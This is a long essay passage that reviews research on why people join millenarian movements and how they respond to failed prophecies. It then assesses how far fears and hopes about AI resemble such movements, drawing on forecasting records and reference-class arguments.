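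Apart from Aberle's work on the Navajo, scholars in this field mostly started with places where a movement had arisen and looked for earlier hardship there. To show that hardship leads people to join, they would also need to study places with equal hardship where no movement appeared, and compare each movement's members with neighbours who did not join.

### Recruitment through friends

In the early 1960s John Lofland and Rodney Stark, two sociologists at Berkeley, observed a small religious group as it recruited members in the San Francisco Bay Area. A missionary from Korea had brought the group there, and its members expected God to transform the world within a few years. The group was the beginning of the Unification Church in America, although Lofland and Stark disguised its name.

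"Becoming a World-Saver" (1965) proposed that a full convert had to meet seven conditions. Three concern the person, who felt a lasting sense of strain, tended to look for religious solutions to problems, and was dissatisfied enough with ordinary churches to search for something else. The other four concern the person's situation. The convert met the group at a turning point, such as a divorce or a lost job, formed a close bond with a member, had few competing ties outside, and spent a great deal of time with the group.

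Personal bonds with members seemed to matter most. Some people accepted the doctrine but drifted away because they had no close friend in the group, while others followed friends or relatives into it despite early doubts about its teachings. Lofland and Stark concluded that people converted largely by coming to share their friends' opinions. They also found strain in the converts' lives, but they had no comparison group and acknowledged that many people with similar problems never join anything.

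Stark and William Bainbridge reported more striking evidence about social ties in "Networks of Faith" (1980). In records from a Mormon mission in Washington state, missionaries who knocked on strangers' doors made about one convert per thousand attempts. When they first met someone at the home of a Mormon friend or relative, they succeeded about half the time. Part of this 500-fold difference must arise because people who agree to meet missionaries at a friend's house are probably interested already. The Mormons were also a large, settled church by then, with little of the urgency of a doomsday group. Still, differences in temperament could hardly explain the gap.

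Recruitment through friends can't explain why the first members joined, since someone has to join before a friend can follow. This kind of recruitment also makes a movement's membership depend partly on whom the founders knew. If a movement starts among lonely students, it will probably recruit more lonely students, however much its doctrine might appeal to other people.

### What researchers found when they measured converts

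By the late 1970s much of the public had another explanation for why people joined and stayed, which was brainwashing. In November 1978 more than 900 followers of Jim Jones died in a mass murder and suicide in Guyana. Some parents were already paying "deprogrammers" to seize their adult children from new religions. Deprogrammers often targeted members of the Unification Church, known to outsiders as Moonies, who regarded their Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, as the messiah. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984) cites a poll of a thousand middle-aged Americans in which more people said they did not admire Moon than said so of anyone else except the killer Charles Manson.

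For *The "Moonies"* (1979), the psychiatrist Marc Galanter and colleagues gave a 216-item questionnaire to a representative sample of 237 members. The members scored below the average for people of their age and sex on a scale of general psychological well-being. They also reported significantly more neurotic distress before their conversion than after it. At face value, this supports both the selection claim, that unhappy people joined, and the comfort claim, that joining made them feel better, though still not as well as their peers.

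The comparison with the time before conversion depends on memory, though. Converts in many religions learn to describe their lives as a rescue, which can make them remember the past as worse than it was. Members also had a practical reason to say they were well, because some parents were asking courts for custody of their adult children. Neither problem explains why members scored below their peers. That may be because many of them lived communally, slept little and spent long days raising money from strangers.

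For *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), Galanter followed 104 guests through a 21-day series of Unification Church workshops, rather than relying on members' memories of joining. After two days 71 per cent had left, and only 9 per cent, about nine people, eventually joined. Those who joined had weaker ties to people outside the Church. This fits Lofland and Stark's model better than it fits the idea that the Church attracted the mentally ill, but nine people are too few to give a reliable picture of the typical joiner.

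In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, compared members of the Unification Church with guests who had declined to join and with young people from similar backgrounds who had no connection with the Church. Of about 1,000 people who attended one of the Church's overnight programmes in 1979, 90 per cent had no further involvement. About 8 per cent joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4 per cent were still members two years later.

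Barker found that guests who seemed especially suggestible, such as those who were drifting or had a history of psychiatric trouble, tended either not to join or to leave soon afterwards. The members who stayed came largely from stable, respectable, middle-class homes where their parents had taught them to value service to others. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if the Church had been preying on weak minds.

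Defenders of the brainwashing theory interpreted her figures differently. They pointed out that only about 1 per cent of the people at Billy Graham's evangelical rallies answered his call to come forward, and that those people then went home to their families and jobs. Moonies became full-time missionaries, so they argued that keeping almost 4 per cent was remarkable. But this comparison makes the Church's methods look more effective than they were, because people who agree to spend a night with a religious group are already more interested than most of a stadium crowd. Even if the methods were powerful, that wouldn't mean the recruits were unstable, since brainwashing could explain why ordinary people joined.

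Galanter's and Barker's results may both be right, because his 1979 survey compared members with their peers, while her most telling comparison was with other workshop guests. If 20 per cent of young adults were seriously distressed, along with 40 per cent of those who accepted a workshop invitation and 30 per cent of those who then joined, members would be more distressed than their peers but less distressed than the other guests. This pattern would make sense if unhappy people were curious about the Church but the Church had little use for recruits too distressed to work all day. That explanation wouldn't account for why Barker's members came from such steady homes, although people from steady homes can still have an unhappy year at university.

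The Church kept some disturbed members, since Galanter reported that it had a centre for managing them. But it may still have lost many others, as effective altruism may have lost some of its anxious members. The National Study of Youth and Religion summarises a dissertation which suggested that another religious community, whose members had good mental health, may also have lost many of its less steady ones.

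Galanter also studied people who left. In *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts* (1983), 23 of 66 former members said they had serious emotional problems after leaving, but an average of 3.8 years later the group seemed to have settled into stable lives. Most still felt loyal to the Church and its beliefs, though those who had gone through deprogramming were more hostile. The distress after leaving fits the claim that these movements comfort their members, but these people had often lost their home, friends and occupation at once, which would upset most people whatever they believed.

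Former members may not have answered Galanter's questionnaire entirely frankly, either. He described it as anonymous, yet the team that found them also told him which ones had gone through deprogramming. Langone's *Research on Destructive Cults* raises a related problem with Galanter's later survey of married members. Only 66 per cent returned it, and the unhappy ones may not have wanted to admit their feelings, perhaps even to themselves.

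On this evidence, unhappiness and weak social ties probably made young people more willing to try the Unification Church, but neither amounts to mental illness. The evidence covers only one church, which recruited mostly young adults in the 1970s and early 1980s. Medieval weavers or Melanesian villagers might have joined millenarian movements for quite different reasons.

### *When Prophecy Fails*

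People may join a movement for one reason and stay for another. The best-known account of why they stay is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It is about Dorothy Martin, the housewife from the Chicago suburbs who believed beings from other planets sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. The messages warned of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and promised flying saucers would collect the believers the day before. The psychologists and several paid observers joined her group, pretending to believe.

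No saucer came. Early on the 21st, Martin received a message, later known as the Christmas message, that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Members who had turned away most reporters now contacted the press themselves. On Christmas Eve they sang carols and waited for the aliens again.

The psychologists explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. A man who has lost his job over a prophecy can't comfortably admit that it was false. He can explain the failure away, and he will find his explanation more convincing if other people accept it, so he starts recruiting. Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997), in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, list the five conditions that the theory requires:

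- Members hold the belief with deep conviction.
- They have acted on it in ways that are hard to undo.
- The prediction is specific enough to fail clearly.
- The evidence of failure is undeniable.
- Members have the support of fellow believers.

None of the five is about temperament. If the theory is right, a stable person who had sold her house to prepare for the flood would respond the same way as an unstable one.

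Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, argues in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) that the book misrepresents what happened. He compared it with the researchers' notes, from a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers, and with UFO magazines of the time. He found that the group had recruited eagerly before the flood was due. Martin's messages told her to spread the news. Charles Laughead, a doctor and her chief follower, sent two warnings to editors, and a magazine published both. When some teenage boys visited, Laughead and others pressed them to believe, in what Festinger and Schachter privately called "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids".

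The psychologists also described similar visits differently. In early December, Martin and a follower spent more than an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot. The book includes this in its account of a group that barely recruited. On 18 December, she lectured an Air Force sergeant for over an hour and a half, and the book uses his visit to show how much energy members were putting into recruiting.

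The researchers' interference is even more damaging. Martin took Riecken for an important spiritual figure and called him Brother Henry. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked her first explanation, walked out, and begged Laughead to reassure him about his own doubts. Riecken's plea prompted Laughead to say that he had cut every bridge and "can't afford to doubt", which is almost a definition of dissonance. Riecken then went back in and announced that his doubts had gone, and Martin wrote the Christmas message. Another observer faked messages from space. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the psychologists and their observers made up about a third of the group.

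Belief in the prophecy didn't last either. The group soon dissolved, and in 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a physical rescue. She later taught new followers under the name Sister Thedra, but the 24 volumes of her teachings don't describe or defend the prediction. Festinger's accounts also conflict. In 1956 he and his co-authors counted 33 people at the Michigan meetings, of whom only 8 were heavily committed. A year later he described Martin's group as 25 to 30 people who believed the messages completely.

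Kelly argues convincingly that the book's contrast between before and after is unreliable, and nobody can know what the group would have done without Brother Henry. But he goes too far in concluding that every major claim in the book is false. He accepts that members kept acting as if they believed for up to several days. He found no record that the Laugheads ever renounced the prophecy, only that they stopped promoting it. Charles Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Kelly treats this as backing down, but believers in many movements have defended a failed prophecy by reinterpreting it this way. The group also broke up under unusual pressure, since the police were pursuing Martin and a court had taken custody of the Laugheads' youngest daughter after relatives questioned her father's sanity.

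The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly focused too narrowly on recruiting and should have paid more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the failure. Kelly replies that Festinger and his colleagues didn't count a general belief in UFOs as persistence, just as they didn't expect disappointed Christians to give up Christianity. A commenter on LessWrong's *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* objected more playfully that Festinger is a better example of his theory than Martin was, because his prediction failed, he explained the evidence away, and he then won over a great many people. Ambition would explain Festinger's behaviour equally well.

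Dissonance theory doesn't depend on this one group. The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones respond to a New Yorker article that questioned the theory in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a column reposted on QOSHE. They say thousands of experiments have tested the theory, and that it never implied belief would always grow stronger after a failure or stay strong forever. They cite a 1975 experiment in which Christians read an article indicating that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who accepted the article as true later believed in his divinity more strongly.

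The largest recent test of dissonance theory had mixed results. Many laboratories asked people to write an essay against their own opinion, and the writers did move towards the view in the essay. The theory also predicts that people who feel free to refuse will move further, but they didn't. The Harmon-Joneses reply that even the participants with supposedly little choice felt that they had some. *When Replication Fails*, the research team's response to its critics, says that weak methods, such as using too few participants, are common in dissonance research. Even a flawless experiment of this kind would show only that people adjust their opinions in a laboratory. To learn whether a movement lasts for years after its predicted date has passed, researchers have to study movements themselves.

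### After the date has passed

Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, argues that outsiders notice little about millenarian movements except the prediction, and so overlook the shared worldview, rituals, songs and friendships that also hold members together. When the predicted event doesn't happen, members usually decide that it took place invisibly, on a spiritual level, which nobody can disprove. In 1814 the English prophet Joanna Southcott, aged 64, announced that she would give birth to a divine child. Several doctors agreed that she was pregnant, but no baby came and she died soon afterwards. Most of her followers stayed, and a new leader said that the child had gone straight from the womb to heaven.

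Melton concluded that failed prophecies tend to strengthen religious groups. Dawson (1999), in *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists*, reviewed three decades of research and agreed that many groups survive them, though for more complicated reasons than Festinger gave.

Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that studies overstate how often groups survive a failed prophecy, because surviving groups are easier to find and study than those that vanish. If 100 small groups set a date and 20 survive its failure, scholars might hear of 15 of the survivors but only 10 of the 80 that collapse. The survival rate among the groups they knew about would then be 60 per cent, rather than the true 20 per cent. Kelly also reports that of the five groups Melton gave as examples of survival, two broke up immediately, one lost a great many members, and the fate of another can't be verified.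 Dawson counted a Canadian group as a survivor although, according to his own source, it no longer existed.

The two sides have argued over the same movement. William Miller, a farmer from New York state, calculated from the Bible that Christ would return in about 1843, and tens of thousands of Americans eventually waited for him on 22 October 1844. Festinger and his co-authors wrote that the movement had virtually disappeared by the next spring. Melton objected that several million Millerites are alive today, counting members of the churches that descend from the movement. The largest of these, the Seventh-day Adventist Church, teaches that Christ began a new stage of his work in heaven on that day in 1844. But it had only about 3,500 members when it was founded in 1863. Most of Miller's followers had gone elsewhere, and the church grew mainly by converting people who had not waited for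 Christ in 1844.

Kelly also argues that groups do better after a failed prediction if they based it on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than if it came from a leader's own revelations. This fits Melton's point about shared worldviews. A disappointed Millerite could doubt Miller's arithmetic and keep her faith in scripture, but Martin's followers had only Martin's word for the flood.

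Later studies have given little support to Festinger's more surprising prediction, that believers recruit harder after a prophecy fails. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden tested it on an American Pentecostal group that had spent 42 days in shelters in 1960, waiting for a nuclear war. Members came out with their faith largely intact but no new wish to convert anyone. Kelly also cites Richard Singelenberg's research on Dutch Jehovah's Witnesses, many of whom had expected the end in 1975. Melton studied the Universal Link, a loose network of spiritualists who expected a visible event involving atomic energy by Christmas 1967.

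| Group and date | Did the group survive? | Did members recruit harder? |
|---|---|---|
| Martin's followers, 1954 | No | They approached the press for a few days, but Kelly sees no real increase |
| Pentecostals in shelters, 1960 | Yes, at least at first | No |
| Universal Link, 1967 | Yes, with a spiritual reinterpretation | Melton found no noticeable increase |
| Dutch Jehovah's Witnesses, 1975 | Yes | No, recruiting suffered |
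| Bahá'í sect in Montana, 1980 | In part, since two branches disbanded | The leaders did, but followers generally didn't |

The last of these groups shows most clearly why members might stay. Its founder, Leland Jensen, was a chiropractor who had a revelation in prison soon after his conviction for sexually molesting a 15-year-old patient. He predicted that a nuclear war would begin on 29 April 1980, and his followers built and stocked fallout shelters. Robert Balch and two students spent that night in the shelters with them. Balch and colleagues then studied the group on and off until 1996, by which time Jensen and his deputy, Neal Chase, had made 20 failed predictions.

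Jensen and Chase behaved much as Festinger would have expected. After each failure they issued press releases insisting they had been right, and urged members to find more recruits. Chase predicted that a nuclear bomb would destroy New York in late November 1992. When terrorists set off a conventional bomb at the World Trade Center three months later, he found a verse in the Book of Daniel about "a season and a time" and took a season to mean three months. He declared his prediction correct to the second, and after several more failures he claimed a perfect record.

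Their followers mostly adapted less dramatically. Branches in Wyoming and Arkansas disbanded after 1980. Members who stayed learned to add disclaimers to each new prediction beforehand, so they had less to explain afterwards. They no longer kept shelters, so they lost little when a date failed. They gradually turned to everyday concerns, but still professed loyalty to Jensen and the Bahá'í faith and talked as if the end were near. In 1994 the group had 66 members in Montana and fewer than 20 in other states.

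Balch and colleagues call Jensen's sect a classic example of the theory that founders become messiahs to make up for the collapse of their own lives. That theory concerns Jensen's stability, and his followers look rather different. About a third of members over the years had college degrees, and they tended to be exceptionally well informed about religion and international politics.

A failed prophecy can also make a group look more fervent without making anyone in it more convinced, if the least committed people leave. Of the 33 people at the Michigan meetings, Festinger and his co-authors classed 8 as heavily committed, 7 as having some doubts and 18 as hardly members at all. If only those 18 had left, the heavily committed share would have risen from 24 to 53 per cent. An observer who knew only the average level of belief before and after the flood was due could easily have concluded that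 disappointment had strengthened members' faith.

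## How far does concern about AI resemble a millenarian movement?

Beliefs about AI share several features with the movements that Miller, Martin and Jensen led. The hope that AI will make people immortal resembles those movements most closely. The AI-doom view fits less well, because it promises no salvation after the catastrophe and does not claim to come from revelation. Scholars of religion have written more about the hope than about the fear, so critics who call the AI-doom view a religion are often borrowing a comparison that scholars first applied to more optimistic beliefs about AI.

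### What scholars have compared

The comparison owes most to Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: believers felt alienated from the world, longed for a new, heavenly one, and expected purified bodies to live in it. He found the same elements in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who hoped that people would escape their bodies by copying their minds into machines. He argued that in these books evolution, rather than God, guarantees that the new world will come. His book of the same name (Geraci, 2010) extended the argument to virtual reality.

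James Hughes, a sociologist who was active in transhumanism (the movement to overcome ageing, suffering and other human limits with technology), covered both hopes and fears in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He described a hopeful vision that some call the "Techno-rapture", in which people who adopt the technology early enough become superintelligent and everyone else may be left behind. He placed Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, on the fearful side. In 2000 Joy had called for a voluntary end to work on some kinds of genetics, robotics and nanotechnology. Joy and Kurzweil expected much the same technologies at much the same time, and disagreed mainly about whether the result would be heaven or hell. Despite that disagreement, they issued a joint statement in 2005 condemning the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

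Hughes thought that millennial habits of mind lead people into four errors: excessive optimism, excessive pessimism, fatalism, and the conviction that one person or group has a unique part to play in history. But he didn't think that a warning is false because it resembles millennial belief. People who feared the end of the world during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had good reason to.

He also found millennial hopes well outside Christianity, including among Chinese rebels whose leaders claimed to be Maitreya, the next Buddha. These cases complicate Geraci's claim in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that belief in transcendent machines results from the apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture. If people in many cultures tell such stories, Kurzweil might have told one without any Christian influence. Researchers could test Geraci's claim by asking computer scientists who grew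 up in Japan, India and the United States what they expect from AI, though American films could have influenced the answers in all three countries.

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied one hopeful group and one fearful one. The hopeful group was about 60 people, mostly young men, at a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university. One speaker urged them to use technology to phase out suffering. When Singler remarked that the group's search for the ultimate ground of "the good" sounded rather like talk about God, members strongly denied it.

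Her fearful group was LessWrong, and her main example was a thought experiment called Roko's Basilisk. In 2010 a user named Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might torture everyone who had known it was possible but hadn't helped build it, because the threat would make people build it sooner. Yudkowsky banned the subject, saying the post had done some readers "actual psychological damage". Other users compared the idea to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God in case he exists, or said they had heard it all before in Sunday school.

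Singler concluded that anxiety lies behind both groups, since even the hopeful one was unhappy with the world as it is. That conclusion is hard to test, because if hope and despair both count as signs of anxiety, it isn't clear what someone could say about AI that would count as evidence of calm. The Basilisk is also an odd example of the fears on LessWrong, because a machine that judges and punishes people is much more like the God of Sunday school than the indifferent machine of the standard argument.

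In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, treats the Basilisk as a larger and more influential belief community than any AI church. He gives no count of its believers, and Yudkowsky replied to the idea by saying he hoped it was false. Epstein's other examples are better. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered a church called Way of the Future to worship a godhead based on AI. He closed it in 2021 and announced in 2023 that he was reviving it with a "couple thousand people". Lincoln Cannon, a leading Mormon transhumanist, told Epstein that the resurrection of the dead and the technological singularity are the same thing. Levandowski and Cannon are the most literal cases of religion in the AI world, and both look forward to superintelligence.

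Émile Torres argues that people who fear AI and people who want to build it as fast as possible belong to a single faith. On this view, the faith includes Andreessen, who calls AI risk a cult. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru named this faith TESCREAL in 2023, after seven overlapping movements that include transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. Torres grew up evangelical, then became a transhumanist to fill what they have called "a religion-shaped hole", and now describes themself as an apostate. They told Religion News Service that the two camps are having a family dispute, because both want people to re-engineer themselves and colonise space and disagree mainly about how to do it.

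The history of Yudkowsky's institute supports Torres to some extent. In 2000 Yudkowsky thought the singularity was good and that people should help bring it about, and he now campaigns to stop anyone from building superintelligence. But many people who share his fear came to it in other ways. Hinton, for instance, spent his career developing neural networks. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and leaves out much of the history of AI. Brennan objected that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many people in AI safety think it could kill everyone or make them immortal. That is a large difference for two branches of one faith, although Brennan conceded that closely related sects annoy each other the most.

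The most recent version of this comparison, Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), draws the strongest conclusion from it. Thelot fits AI to a plot with six stages: a soiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a saving intervention and utopia. Thelot says the similarities show that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

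The same plot fits the hole in the ozone layer. Industrial society was polluting the air, and in 1974 two chemists warned that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. A hole opened over Antarctica, governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out, and the layer is now slowly recovering. This warning was true, and because the plot fits true and false warnings equally well, a government can't use it to tell them apart. Thelot also assembles the AI version of the plot from people who disagree, taking the prophecy and the utopia mostly from optimists and the threat to survival from doomers.

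### Comparing the features

Comparing particular features is more useful than matching plots, as long as the fears and the hopes get separate columns.

| Feature | Millerites in 1844 | Kurzweil's singularity | AI-doom view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminence | A fixed day | 2045 | Often years or decades away, usually with a probability |
| Totality | The whole world | The whole world | The whole world |
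| Salvation afterwards | For the faithful | Through merging with machines | None |
| An elect | The faithful | People who adopt the technology in time | Some believers feel they are among the few who understand, but this won't save them |
| Revealed source | The Bible | None | None, though a few writers have great influence |
| Response to a missed date | Most left, and some reinterpreted the date | Not yet due | Forecasters have mostly published new dates |

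People such as Coxon, who talk about the end of this decade, do resemble millenarians in their sense of imminence. Hughes cites the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who noticed that predictions of immortality through machines mostly fall within the predictor's own expected lifetime, and suspected wishful thinking. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked 95 predictions of human-level AI in 2012 and did not find that pattern, but over a third of the predictions put it about 15 to 25 years after they were made. That is soon enough to be exciting and late enough for people to forget who made the prediction. Wishful thinking is also a poor explanation for expecting to be killed. The use of probabilities further weakens the resemblance, because someone who accepts Hubinger's figure still has reason to save for retirement, whereas some Millerites left their crops in the fields in 1844.

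Totality tells us very little. A warning about a large asteroid would also concern everyone on Earth, because of what asteroids do.

Fears of AI doom differ from hopes for AI in offering no salvation. Hughes defines millennialism as the expectation that a perfect world will replace this one, and notes that very few movements have foretold an end with nothing good to follow. Even in Norse myth, after most of the gods and nearly all humans die at Ragnarok, a new earth rises and the survivors live in peace. He thinks belief in a final, unredeemed end became popular only in more secular times, especially after the invention of nuclear weapons. The AI-doom view is therefore closer to the apocalyptic ideas of the 1950s than to the Book of Revelation.

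Many people who fear an AI catastrophe also imagine a paradise, but only if the catastrophe doesn't happen. They want to prevent it and mostly think that governments could. Millerites believed that the destruction of the world was the way to paradise and that nobody could or should prevent it. Thelot says that the cataclysm is necessary for paradise in both stories, which is wrong about the AI-doom view.

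The resemblance is stronger in the idea of an elect, a chosen few. Members of MIRI's circle told one another that very few people were really trying to save the world, which is close to Hughes's fourth error. However, a Millerite expected her faith to save her. The belief that AI will kill everyone offers status and a sense of purpose, but it would not save the believer if it came true.

The arguments for AI catastrophe are set out in books and papers that anyone may dispute, not in a revealed source, and members of the AI safety community dispute them constantly. Epstein calls Yudkowsky "a kind of prophetic hero" for several groups of rationalists. If he were a prophet in Miller's sense, his followers would adopt his estimate of the risk, but Hubinger's estimate is far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty, and nobody has expelled Hubinger for it. Most people who read about AI risk do have to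 trust somebody because they can't check the technical claims themselves, but so do most people who believe in the Big Bang.

Hughes also says that millennialists tend to dismiss ordinary politics and to divide people into friends and enemies of the cause. The AI safety community seldom dismisses politics, since much of it lobbies for laws and treaties, but it may be more inclined to divide people this way, judging by the parties Brennan described. Hughes expected violence whenever believers give particular scientists or firms a special role in the end of the world, as the Unabomber did, and the firebomb attack on Altman's home seems to fit that warning.

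### What forecasters did when they were wrong

Martin's group and the Montana sect predicted disasters for specific dates, and the dates passed without them. The AI-doom view has had no failure comparable to the Millerites' on 22 October 1844, because hardly anyone has named a day, or even a year, by which AI will certainly have killed everyone. Researchers can only study how forecasters responded when their smaller predictions were wrong, and most of those were about when powerful AI would arrive.

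Some early predictions of superhuman AI named dates that have passed without it. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, though he said he would be surprised only if it hadn't happened by 2030. In 2001 Yudkowsky's institute, which then intended to build a superintelligence itself, guessed that it would succeed between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It had not succeeded by 2020. Yudkowsky became convinced of the danger in the early 2000s, before the predicted date had passed, so the failed prediction can't have caused the doctrine to change from promising salvation to predicting doom, as a critic might suggest.

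*AI 2027* is a better test because it contains many small predictions that its authors later revisited. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues published this month-by-month scenario in April 2025. In it, AI companies automate their own research in 2027 and have superintelligence by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, the machines wipe out humanity in 2030. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for the breakthrough, but their median forecasts, the dates by which they thought it had a 50% chance of happening, were somewhat later.

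Early in 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65 per cent of the predicted speed, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, a milestone due two years after publication would take about three. By the time of this review, Kokotajlo had moved his own estimate to around 2030. In April 2026, after a run of faster progress, the group moved its forecasts earlier again.

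Neal Chase declared his missed prediction about New York correct to the second, while Kokotajlo's group published a number that made its scenario look too fast and has revised its dates in both directions. Forecasts from surveys of AI researchers also moved sharply, though there was no failed date to explain away. In 2022 the researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060. A year later the date was 2047, whereas a movement that was only postponing its disappointment would have moved the date later.

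This is limited evidence, because *AI 2027* marked its own work, chose how to combine the scores, and has graded only one year of predictions. Those predictions were also about the speed of progress, and a forecaster can be scrupulous about dates without ever reconsidering whether the machines would kill anyone.

Members of the community have begun to worry about how a series of missed dates would look. In the discussion of *Consider chilling out in 2028*, one commenter feared that people would remember confident predictions that advanced AI would arrive early, and that this would cause a lot of social conflict. The commenter wanted to help write similar scenarios with later dates. Hedging in advance is not always a sign of honesty, since Jensen's followers also learned to add disclaimers before each new prediction.

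The useful difference between hedged predictions is whether the outcome can count against them. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that superhuman AI will exist by the end of 2027 and another gives 20 per cent. If it doesn't exist by then, the evidence favours the second by four to one, because the second gave that outcome an 80 per cent chance and the first gave it 20 per cent. A follower of Jensen who said the bomb would fall unless God decided otherwise had made a prediction that no outcome could count against. If powerful AI still seems three years away in 2036, and the people who expected it in 2027 are as confident as ever, the comparison with the Montana sect will be much harder to dismiss.

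### "Doomsday predictions have always failed"

Many people see no need to examine any of this because every earlier prediction of doom was wrong. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) adds nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, and concludes that the demand for technological apocalypses is "much greater than the supply". Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, observes that prophetic books have a poor record of predicting apocalypses.

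An argument from a reference class judges a new case by the record of similar past cases. Here, the argument is that predictions of the end of the world have always failed, that the AI-doom view is such a prediction, and that it will therefore probably fail too. A simple rule proposed by the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance of success by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 200 failures and no successes, the next prediction would have a 1 in 202 chance of coming true, or about half a per cent.

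The calculation is sound, but its result depends on which past cases it includes. Most of the dates on the list are religious predictions, which prophets derived from scripture, visions or numerology. None of these sources has any known connection with floods or wars. That explains why the predictions failed, but it would explain a failure of the AI-doom view only if the arguments about AI were equally unconnected with how AI systems work.

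If concern about AI is classed with past warnings by scientists, the record is mixed. The warning about ozone was right. The biologist Paul Ehrlich was badly wrong in 1968 when he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Two attempts to count false alarms reached very different results. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who are critics of climate policy, collected 26 past alarms that scientists, politicians and the media had endorsed, and reported that every one was false. A 2013 report from the European Environment Agency, which favours precaution, examined 88 supposed false alarms and found that only four were clearly false, though the evidence on many of the others was still unsettled. Neither group chose its cases at random, and each group's result matched its existing views.

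Warnings about new technologies have a mixed record as well. British factory inspectors reported the harm done by asbestos dust in 1898, and doctors objected to leaded petrol in the 1920s. Both were right, and most governments took decades to act. In 2008 some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists could show beforehand that they were wrong, because cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without harm, but there is no comparable natural experiment for superintelligence.

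The millennium bug is hard to classify as either a useful alarm or a false one. Programmers had stored years as two digits, and people warned that computers would fail when 1999 became 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Hughes presents this as a useful alarm and notes that many analysts think the repairs averted serious failures. But some countries that did far less, such as Italy, had about as few problems, so much of the spending was probably unnecessary.

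| Reference class | Its record | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dated religious prophecies | More than 200 failures | Almost no danger, if the sources are equally poor |
| Warnings by scientists | Some right, some badly wrong | The quality of the evidence matters more than the record |
| Warnings about new technologies | Often right about harm, never yet about extinction | Some harm is likely, while extinction would be unprecedented |

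Palladium's list also mixes forecasts that something will happen with warnings about what would happen if people did something. The lack of a nuclear war does not refute the physicists who said that one could end civilization. Yudkowsky and Soares's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also a conditional warning, so years without a superintelligence are not evidence for or against it.

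Failed predictions of the end of the world are still a reason to doubt new ones. People evidently find such stories easy to believe, so we should expect to hear many false ones and start with a low estimate of the probability that a new one is true. But the failures don't show how much a good argument should raise that estimate.

### Who would record a correct forecast?

People who fear AI have another reply to the argument from failed predictions. If a forecast of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be alive to record it. Any list of past extinction forecasts will therefore contain only failures, however likely extinction is.

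Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom worked out a general version in 2010 and called it the anthropic shadow. Suppose a catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given era, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Out of 100 worlds like ours, 50 escape the catastrophe and 5 suffer it and survive. Only about 9 per cent of the 55 worlds that still have observers will have the catastrophe in their past, even though its true chance was 50 per cent. If nobody could survive it, no observers would ever find it in their past.

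The argument that nobody would be left to observe a correct prediction of doom excuses far fewer failed predictions than its users sometimes suppose. It applies only to disasters that leave no witnesses, and most of the failed predictions were about other things. Plenty of people would have noticed a flood in Chicago, a nuclear bomb in New York or the return of Christ, and billions would have survived a famine that killed hundreds of millions. These failures still count against the methods that produced those predictions.

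Survivors may still learn something about a risk from having survived it. Suppose someone hands you a revolver that is equally likely to be empty or to have one bullet in its six chambers, and makes you fire it at your own head ten times, spinning the cylinder before each shot. If you survived, it would be strange to go on thinking that the gun was as likely as not to be loaded, even though you could never have observed the other outcome. You would survive only about 16 per cent of the time with a loaded gun and always with an empty one, so the chance that it was loaded falls from 50 to about 14 per cent. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar point with coin tosses, arguing that once you know what happened in the past, the fact that you exist shouldn't change your estimate any further. Others replied that extinction is different because only one result can ever be observed,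 and philosophers still disagree about such cases.

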